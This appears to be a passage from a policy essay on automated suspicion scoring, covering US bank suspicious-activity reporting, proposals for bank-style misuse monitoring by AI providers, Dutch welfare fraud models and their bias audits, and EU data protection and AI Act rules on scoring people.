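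But showing that an investigation is tied to a report is much weaker than showing that it started with one. In 88.6% of the new IRS investigations, the main subject had at least one filing under the Act, so most of the filings either supported a case that had begun some other way or played no part in it. Filings can help to prove a case because they record who paid whom. But an investigation can also lead to a report. In Baer's example, bad publicity prompts the bank's report, and the publicity may have come from an investigation. *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), a staff report of the House Judiciary Committee, alleges that the FBI tips off banks about people it finds suspicious and encourages the banks to file reports. Such a report repeats the investigators' own suspicion, and adds evidence only if the bank finds something in the account.

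None of these figures measures the precision of the reports. Dividing FBI arrests by reports filed gives about one arrest for every 800 reports, but this ignores other agencies, people who are the subject of several reports, and reports that help years later. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that most of the 28.7 million filings under the Act have nothing to do with suspicion. That is true, but it counts more against the $10,000 cash rule than against the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports.

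### Closed accounts

A bank doesn't have to close an account after reporting its owner, but it has reasons to. American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* says that filing a report amounts to formally acknowledging that the customer poses an elevated risk. Closing the account also saved the bank the expense of continuing to review it. FinCEN suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and this gradually turned into an expectation that they would keep reviewing the account. The October 2025 guidance removed some of this pressure by stating that banks don't need to conduct a separate review after a report.

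Banks have also been unsure what they could tell customers. In September 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified that only the report and anything that would reveal it are secret. A bank may say that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity, discuss the dates and amounts of the payments, and ask where the money came from. It may do all this even if the customer could guess that a report exists. This gives innocent customers a better chance to explain themselves, but the clarification doesn't require banks to give reasons or hear an appeal.

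There is little evidence about which customers lose their accounts. FinCEN's annual review counts reports, searches and arrests, but not account closures. Cannabis businesses are an exception, because banks label their reports on them by type. About 13% of these reports record that the bank ended the relationship, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Roughly 80% note that a transaction involved a cannabis business, with no suspicion of anything else. The share of businesses that lost an account could be well above 13%, because a bank can file many reports on an open account but normally files only one when it closes an account.

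It is even harder to establish whether closures have a disparate impact, meaning that they burden one group more than another, intentionally or not. People who don't know that their bank reported them can't compare their treatment with anyone else's. The political dispute has centred on customers who say that banks dropped them for their views. Rules issued in April and June 2026 forbid three federal regulators from pressuring banks to drop customers over political or religious beliefs, or over lawful but unpopular business. Under these rules, a bank can still close such an account on its own initiative.

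### Looser rules

Hurley said in a release from FinCEN (2025) that the Treasury wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity". In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed to let banks move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk customers and activities. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running it. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In November, FinCEN also proposed more flexible checks on customers, FDIC (2026) announced.

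The April proposal would reduce the expected cost of a missed launderer in the comparison above, and the 2025 guidance has already reduced the cost of deciding not to file. Both changes raise the threshold for reporting, so banks should file fewer needless reports and will probably miss a few more launderers. FinCEN still imposes large fines. In August 2026, it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty ever against a broker-dealer.

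### Bank-style duties for AI companies

Early proposals to copy the banking rules for AI dealt with access to computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that companies renting out the hardware for advanced AI verify who their clients are, as banks do. According to GZERO Media's *Banking rules are coming to AI*, the US Commerce Department proposed similar checks for cloud companies in January 2024 to stop foreign groups from training dangerous models on American machines.

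Wheeler, a crime-data consultant, wants to extend the duties to the use of AI models. Companies would verify the identity of customers whose software uses their models on a large scale. They would monitor for specific kinds of misuse, such as malware, weapons and fraud, and send "suspicious usage reports" to a central agency, whose examiners would test the monitoring. Wheeler argues that a rule requiring monitoring, bans and reports is easy to write, while nobody knows how to write one for safe training. AI companies already do much of this voluntarily.

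The identity checks are the most promising part to copy. As de Mello Barreto (2025) points out in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a user banned by one company can move to another company's model. A verified identity would make bans harder to evade, and the company could check it without guessing anyone's purpose. Identity checks would do nothing about models that people run on their own computers, as Wheeler concedes.

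Reporting is harder to justify, but De Mello Barreto argues that bank monitoring shows how reporting rules can respect privacy. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, partly because the government couldn't access the records directly without legal process and partly because the rules covered specific categories of transaction. An AI law could have similar limits. Software would scan only for signs of catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons, and the company would delete the data after a set period. Police could not use the data for lesser crimes, and users could sue over improper access.

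That precedent is weaker than it looks, because banks have reported suspicions centrally only since 1992. The government receives suspicious activity reports without any legal process, and 464 agencies can now search FinCEN's database. A system copied from today's banking system would therefore lack legal process, one of the main protections the court relied on in 1974.

Conversations also reveal more than payments do, a problem that De Mello Barreto recognises. A payment to a clinic suggests a medical appointment, but a chat may contain the patient's symptoms, her fears and what she hasn't told her husband. American courts have traditionally given little protection to information that people hand to a company, including bank records. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected mobile phone location data, in part because it reveals so much about a person. Chats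 could qualify for the same reason, although users type them deliberately, while phones transmit their location automatically.

Banks must look for suspicious activity as well as report it, and an AI law that required the same might also turn a company's scanning into a government search, which the Constitution restricts. Online platforms must report child sexual abuse material that they find, but they don't have to look for it, and appeals courts have upheld that law on the ground that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". An AI law that required only reporting would avoid this problem, but a company could then escape the duty by not looking, or by designing its service so that it can't read the chats.

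AI companies would also need to know what to look for. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) argues that even in banking, there is often no stable definition of suspicious behaviour in advance. Software flags behaviour that resembles patterns in its data, and the line between normal and suspicious moves as the data and models change. Banks manage without a settled list, but partly by filing millions of reports, and they also have published descriptions of known schemes and dollar thresholds such as $5,000. Chats have no equivalent of a dollar threshold. Restricting the duty to report to a few listed dangers would reduce the number of reports, but a security researcher and a criminal may still ask for the same piece of malware.

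AI companies would probably over-report if they faced the same incentives as banks. The Walrus' *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* (2026) takes seriously the concern that companies would report ambiguous signals to avoid liability, harming privacy and trust. In the invented chatbot service, if the fear of fines led reviewers to keep half of the false flags instead of 1%, they would report about 50 times as many innocent people. Each error could also do more harm, because a report of planned violence may bring armed police to somebody's door, whereas a mistaken bank report may sit unread in a database.

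The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* proposes a narrower alternative. Companies would refer a user to the authorities only after a person had reviewed the case and found a credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence. They would have to publish and follow an escalation policy, but they would have no general duty to monitor and could use their own discretion with content that is worrying but not clearly illegal. This would avoid much of the pressure to over-report, though reviewers would still have to judge from a conversation whether a threat was imminent.

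## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities have scored benefit claimants for more than 20 years, and regulators, judges and journalists have examined several of the systems closely. A mistaken flag on a benefit claim can delay money that a family needs for rent, while a mistaken bank report may never affect the customer. A card issuer can learn from the cardholder whether a flag was right, but a benefits office has to rely on its own investigators, who look mostly at people it already suspects. Their findings also mix lies with honest mistakes, because a parent who misreads a form may submit the same wrong figure as one who cheats.

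### The childcare benefits affair

About 583,000 Dutch households were receiving childcare benefit in 2020. The tax office pays it in advance and checks claims later, so parents who received too much must pay the money back. Paying first also makes fraud easier. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The tax office had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, and the Bulgarian case increased that focus.

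In 2013 the tax office began scoring applications with what it called a risk classification model. The fullest account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax office trained the model on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. The model compared each new application with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month by hand. They could hold back payment in the meantime, and they usually asked the parent for documents. They couldn't see which indicators had produced the score, so they couldn't tell a parent what needed explaining.

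The score estimated the chance that an application was incorrect, not that the parent was cheating. The director of the benefits department said the aim was to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments. Using a score for that purpose is sensible, but it gives no grounds for accusing a parent of fraud.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being non-Dutch raised the score, though the director said this alone couldn't make it high. Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully to claim, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence itself. The tax office had included nationality because of what its earlier checks had found, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision by the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to impose a fine. The tax office removed the indicator in October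 2018, after retraining showed that nationality no longer helped to predict errors.

News coverage, such as that of the Associated Press (2020), focused on dual nationality, which was a separate problem. The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. But in May 2018 the tax office still had second nationalities on file for over 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Staff looked up applicants' nationalities, including second ones, when they suspected organised fraud. In two investigations they requested a list of every applicant with a particular nationality.

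Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Some had to repay thousands of euros. The affair drove families into debt and poverty, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

It is unclear how much of this the model caused. If staff checked 100 applications a month throughout, the model selected about 7,200 in six years. Even if all of those had led to false accusations, most of the accused parents must have come to officials' attention in some other way. Some probably came under suspicion as customers of childcare agencies that the tax office was investigating for organising fraud. The tax office also treated the people it accused severely. The national ombudsman had already called its approach disproportionately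 harsh in 2017.

In November 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three breaches of privacy law: keeping the second nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. The regulator also found the last two discriminatory. The minister accepted the findings. Outside scrutiny had been difficult because the tax office told the regulator in 2017 that it didn't select people for checks by nationality, and corrected this only in April 2019.

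The Dutch tax office received a second fine, of €3.7 million, in April 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list named 270,000 people, and managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The information was often wrong. DutchNews (2022) reported that some of the childcare parents were also on the list.

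### SyRI and the Hague court

The childcare model scored applications to a single office, while Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), run by the Ministry of Social Affairs, could link the files of many public bodies to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The law let SyRI use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts and health insurance. The Hague District Court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

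A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax office, asked the minister for one. A data-processing agency replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and ran the linked files against a risk model. Each indicator was worth points, rarer indicators were worth more, and anyone whose total exceeded a fixed threshold became a potential hit. One of the government's examples of a suspicious pattern was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. The agency then decoded the potential hits and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who decided which people were worth investigating. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of those people to the bodies that had asked for the project.

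Civil rights groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference is necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, that the state should use new technology for it, and that risk profiles didn't in themselves breach Article 8. It also declined to require proof in advance that SyRI caught fraudsters, although the claimants said the projects had produced nothing.

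The court objected that outsiders could not check the system. The government kept the risk model, the indicators and the data used in each project secret. It had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data, or even that it had filed a risk report on them, and the judges found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against such a report. The government said that it had validated the indicators, but it gave the court no way to verify this. The analysts' review of the hits didn't solve the problem, because their method was secret too. No independent body assessed beforehand whether a project needed all the files it was linking, and each participating body judged only the need for its own data.

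The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The judges saw a risk that the model would connect fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, but they didn't find that it had done so. They held that the risk was impossible to assess and that the law contained too few safeguards against it. They decided the case on Article 8, so they didn't rule on the claimants' arguments under European data protection law, including its rules on automated decisions.

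### Inside Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam allowed much more scrutiny. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with the magazine WIRED, asked dozens of cities how their fraud models worked. Only Rotterdam handed over the trained model and its code. The city refused to release the training data, but then accidentally included it in the code underlying some charts it sent. The data did not include names or postcodes.

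*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the model scored the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. Like many card-fraud models, it was a series of decision trees, in this case 500. The city investigated the highest-scoring people, on average 1,000 a year. Some only had to show bank statements, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors could lead to a cut in benefits or a large repayment.

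A card fraud model can use data about the payment itself, whereas the 315 inputs to Rotterdam's model mostly described the person: age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, mental health history, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' remarks on things like physical appearance. Many of these are not behavioural data, and claimants cannot change them.

To test the effect of each input, Braun and colleagues changed it while keeping everything else the same. They ran the training data through the model twice, once with everyone recorded as a man and once with everyone recorded as a woman, and the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the women. In a similar test on language, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to score above the threshold as people with good Dutch. Younger people scored higher, and age had by far the largest influence of any input. Parents were over-represented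 among the high scores by a factor of 1.7, but by only 1.09 when the team changed parenthood alone, so most of that gap came from other traits that parents have in common. When the team combined several traits, the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man.

These differences are in how often the model flagged people. The team had no record of who had broken the rules, so it couldn't test whether the model was wrong more often about women or people with poor Dutch. A few of the team's hypothetical people were also unlikely, such as 60-year-olds with small children.

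The evidence that the model performed badly overall is stronger. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. When the city chose people at random, it found a violation in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" refers to this hit rate, the model would have been right about 32% of the time, and about two in three of the people investigated would have broken no rule. The training data also included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model learned its heavy penalty for youth from very few young people.

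Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that it risked biased results and that citizens couldn't tell whether it had flagged them, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city had written code to check for disparate impact but never used it. It later accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

### How past investigations distort the data

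About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample, because the city had mixed random checks with anonymous tips and "theme" investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. A model trained on such a mixture learns whom the city used to investigate and how, as well as who breaks the rules.

Suppose a city's northern and southern districts each have 10,000 claimants, of whom 20% have broken a rule. The city investigates 1,000 people in the north and 200 in the south, and finds 200 violations in the north and 40 in the south. Its files now contain five times as many offenders from the north as from the south. If it divides the next year's 1,200 investigations in that proportion, the north gets 1,000 again and the city finds the same imbalance. The extra checks in the north will look justified every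 year, although the violation rate is the same in both districts.

An analyst could catch this mistake by comparing hit rates, which are 20% in both districts. That comparison fails if the districts' cases were selected differently. If the northern cases came from tips, half of which proved right, and the southern ones from random checks, the hit rates would be 50% and 20%, and a model trained on these cases would give northerners much higher fraud scores. Retraining may correct the error once the city starts checking northerners without tips and finds violations in only 20% of cases. But the error may persist if investigators search harder when they know that someone has a high score, because a home visit turns up small breaches that a bank statement would not show.

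The claimants in the SyRI case described a feedback loop in which searching only problem districts uncovers more irregularities there, which confirms the districts' reputation. The childcare model may have contained another version of this loop, because its nationality indicator came from earlier checks. The indicator eventually dropped out when the model was retrained, so such errors don't always last, but the tax office used it for about five years.

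Banks deal with a similar gap in their data by approving a random sample of suspicious payments. A benefits office could similarly investigate a random sample of claimants and train its model only on those cases. Rotterdam had such a sample but combined it with non-random investigations, probably because random checks alone would have provided far fewer violations to train on. An AI company that trains its software on accounts its staff have banned could create the same feedback loop.

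### Amsterdam's choice of a fairness measure

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to take over the first screening of welfare applications from caseworkers. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find something wrong in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

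Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that shows how much each input contributes to a score. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator. Three different employees would then confirm the flag, carry out the investigation and make the final decision, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its entry in a public register of algorithms.

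The training data was again past investigations, about 3,400 of them. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and had the city run tests on the confidential data, notes that the labels were partly subjective, since they recorded whether staff had thought an application worth investigating.

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had investigators recheck the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. Although the model had no access to nationality, it was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones.

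Whether this made the model unfair depended on what the city measured. Among the people it flagged, the model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so a flag on a Dutch applicant was less reliable. But among people whose applications were fine, it flagged 25.9% of the Dutch and 43.9% of the non-Dutch. Flagged Dutch applicants and innocent non-Dutch applicants therefore both had valid grounds to complain of worse treatment.

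The conflict arises because the base rates differ, as they do in the bank account data. The published figures imply that staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this sample worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. To see why this matters, suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and that 200 people in A and 100 in B have broken a rule.

| What the city makes equal | Group | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision | False positive rate | Recall |
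|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | A | 160 | 160 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| | B | 80 | 80 | 50% | 9% | 80% |
| False positive rate and recall | A | 160 | 160 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| | B | 80 | 180 | 31% | 20% | 80% |
| Precision and false positive rate | A | 71 | 71 | 50% | 9% | 36% |
| | B | 80 | 80 | 50% | 9% | 80% |

The first option leaves group A with more than twice B's false positive rate. Flagging another 100 innocent people in B would close that gap, but only 31% of flags in B would then be correct. The last option equalises both precision and the false positive rate, but it misses nearly two-thirds of the offenders in A while catching four-fifths of those in B. So a city that insists on catching the same share of offenders in both groups can't also equalise both precision and false positive rates, unless its score is perfect and flags no innocent people in either group.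 The same is true of software that looks for AI misuse, if some groups of users break the rules more often than others.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, a measure closely related to the false positive rate. The city reasoned that needless investigations were the harm that mattered, and that precision was more a measure of efficiency. The choice seems reasonable, but it was a political one that could not have been settled by testing.

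### The correction and the pilot

To reduce the gap, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had been fine. This weakened the link that the model had learned between traits common among non-Western applicants and a bad application. On the test data, wrongful flags became about equally common in the two groups. But the gap in precision grew, as expected from the arithmetic, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined.

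The people the model would score opposed it. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but wrote in March 2022 that the project should end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

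The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher threshold would have fixed this. Lighthouse Reports gives no firm cause for the reversal of the bias, which may be partly due to chance, given the small number of applications. The correction had worked on one set of applicants but failed on the next.

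The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found "enormous bias" very difficult to justify. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

### The case for scoring

When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers, who were also biased. The city had tested their decisions for comparison, which few authorities do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center that dropping the model was also a decision in favour of a biased process. Nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, and the city has repeatedly postponed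 a promised report on it.

Random checks are fairer in one respect, since everybody has the same chance of selection. But in Rotterdam they would have meant investigating about four innocent people for every person who had done something wrong. Investigators also still decide how hard to look and what counts as a violation, so prejudice can affect the investigation even when selection is random. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated applicants equally but was intrusive for all of them.

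Bias is also easier to find in a model than in a caseworker's decisions. Braun and colleagues could change the gender of every person in Rotterdam's data and see how the scores changed, but nobody can rerun years of a caseworker's decisions that way. This only helps if the authority lets people examine the model. The court couldn't assess the SyRI model, for example. Even in Amsterdam, where the city disclosed nearly everything, the audit found the bias but did not show how to remove it permanently.

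Critics doubt that better models are the answer. In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline listed under NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised Amsterdam informally, argued that the city should instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That model might be just as inaccurate, but people it wrongly flagged would only receive an unnecessary letter.

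## The SCHUFA judgment and European law on scoring people

The SyRI ruling did not settle how European data protection law limits automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, addressed that question in December 2023 in a dispute about a credit score. It has not ruled on a score for AI misuse, so a hypothetical case will help show how far the law reaches.

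A translator in Lyon pays for an AI assistant and uses it for her work. Over three weeks she also asks it how toxic a pesticide is to people, whether she can drink while taking her antidepressant, and how to word a leaflet for a farmers' protest. The provider's software gives her account a misuse score of 0.91 and automatically suspends it, as it does every account that scores above 0.90. She receives an email saying that she has broken the usage policy.

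### A loan refused in Germany

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

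The question mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU read this right as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

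The judges found that the score met every part of the test. The word "decision" was broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person from personal data. As for the effect on OQ, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision when somebody else "draws strongly" on it to make, keep or end a contract with the person scored.

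The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under the judgment, a score counts as a decision only when whoever uses it, such as a bank, draws strongly on it. A bank that treats the score as one consideration among several might not meet that test, and the CJEU set no numerical threshold. The CJEU also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute authorised the scoring.

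### Whether the suspension is an automated decision

The provider itself scored the translator and suspended her, with no person involved, so she can show that there was a decision without relying on the SCHUFA judgment. The judgment would matter if the provider had bought the score from an outside firm, because that firm could then be making an automated decision too.

The law is less clear if an employee approves each suspension. In the invented chatbot service described earlier, reviewers upheld the flags on only about 1,800 of 100,899 accounts, so the outcome depended mostly on the reviewers. If they had approved 98% of the flags, their role would have been much more like that of the banks that relied on SCHUFA. But the CJEU case involved two separate companies, and the court stressed the risk that they could split the work to avoid Article 22. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether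 its reasoning extends to an employee who approves the suspension of every account the software flags.

The effect on her may also be disputed. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting staff online without human involvement. Losing a chatbot used for recipes probably falls short of these. The translator has a stronger case because she has lost a tool she uses for work. The threshold may not be very high, since in 2025 the CJEU applied the same rules to a woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract, without discussing whether the refusal was significant enough.

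If Article 22 applies, the provider needs one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects her interests.
- She has given explicit consent.

Consent is a weak basis if the user only accepted the general terms. Another exception covers decisions authorised by law. According to the preamble, such a law may allow decisions made to prevent fraud or to ensure "the security and reliability of a service", but the provider still needs an actual law and would struggle to find one. Banks can at least cite payment rules that provide for risk scores.

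The provider is left with the contract as its only ground, and will argue that it can't have people check millions of accounts. The translator can answer that software could flag accounts and a person could read her chats before suspending her, which is how OpenAI describes its own process. Her argument seems stronger against a permanent ban than against a brief freeze while somebody checks. Even if the provider wins, it must let her obtain a human review, give her side and contest the decision.

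In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would strengthen the provider's position. It would make clear that an automated decision can be lawful under Article 22 even if a human could have made it. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the move.

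The Commission also wanted the GDPR to apply only to organisations that can themselves identify the person behind the data, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. That might have exempted an outside scoring firm that saw account codes instead of names. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It chose to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so Article 22 continues to apply in its original form.

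### Inferred health, religion and politics

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to health data and to data that reveals things like religion or political opinions. A company needs a specific exception to process this data, and its own legitimate interests don't qualify. It can use the data for automated decisions only if the person has given explicit consent or a law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

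The translator told the assistant about her antidepressant, so that message contains health data that nobody has to infer. She never stated her politics, but somebody could guess them from the leaflet. The CJEU has largely settled that such guesses can count as sensitive data. In a 2022 case about declarations of interests by Lithuanian officials, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that Article 9 therefore applied. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it added that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. If the provider's software labelled the translator as probably left-wing or probably Catholic, those labels would be sensitive data even if they were wrong.

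It is harder to say whether a user's chats are sensitive when nobody has inferred anything sensitive from them. The provider will say that it is looking for poisoners, not for anyone's political views. The user can reply that the 2023 judgment made the company's aim irrelevant. On the broadest reading, almost any long chat history would be sensitive, since most people eventually mention an illness or a religious holiday. A provider would then need explicit consent or a specific law before it could scan chats for misuse. On a narrower reading, Article 9 applies only when the processing actually reveals sensitive information. That reading would be easier to comply with, but the 2023 judgment gives it only limited support.

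The basis for the score may also be disputed. Software that scores whole conversations doesn't necessarily record which message raised the score, so the provider may not know whether the mention of the antidepressant affected it. It could easily have raised the score, because questions about a poison and a medicine together might resemble a plan to harm somebody. If the decision was based on that message, the contract exception would not be enough to justify it.

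### What the provider has to explain

The woman with the €10 phone contract, known in court as CK, lived in Austria. The phone company refused her because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and gave her a score that showed very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain further, but the city authority that had to enforce the order decided that the company had already said enough.

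The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) established that people subject to an automated decision have a right to an explanation of how it was reached. Even if the system is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either to contest the decision. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

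If Article 22 applies to the translator, an email saying that she broke the usage policy is not nearly enough of an explanation. The provider might usefully tell her that four messages about pesticide doses raised her score, which would have been 0.35 without them. It could work this out by removing the messages and running the software again, much as journalists changed the inputs to Rotterdam's welfare model. She could then explain that she was translating a safety manual. If a human made the decision and Article 22 doesn't apply, her right to an explanation is less certain, but she can still ask for her personal data. The CJEU treated a company's credit profile of a person as data that the person could ask to see, and a misuse score is hard to distinguish from such a profile.

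The provider may object that the details are trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company making this objection must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A country can't decide every case in advance, so Austria could not keep a general rule refusing access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

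That procedure establishes who decides, but not how much the provider has to reveal about its misuse detector. Explaining a low credit score may lead a customer to pay off a debt, which benefits everyone, but a poisoner who learns which words raised a misuse score can avoid them next time. The provider therefore has a good reason to withhold exact thresholds and lists of terms. It has a much weaker reason to withhold the translator's own messages, since she wrote them and can probably remember them.

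### The ban on predicting crimes

Data protection law governs how companies may score people, and the EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of scoring. Article 5(1)(d) bans selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the system relies solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, rests on the principle that people should be judged on what they have actually done.

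The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime, when that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of two people whom police suspect of planning an armed robbery, partly because they discussed buying weapons in dark-web chat groups. An AI system may help the investigation by combining information about places with records of where the suspects' vehicles have been. Written messages can therefore count as verifiable facts.

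When police use a system under this exception, the Act classes it as high-risk and requires competent human oversight. Such systems can still be wrong. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Dutch probation staff used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year, and an investigation found that it misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases.

Private companies can also break the ban. The guidelines say the ban may apply when the law gives a company police-like powers, when the police ask it to make predictions for them, or when the law requires it to assess customers' risk of committing particular crimes. Banks have such a duty for money laundering. To stay outside the ban, they should use the data specified in the anti-money-laundering rules and have a person check the results. A company that profiles customers to keep its service safe or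 protect its finances falls outside the ban, as long as it isn't trying to predict whether they will commit a specific crime.

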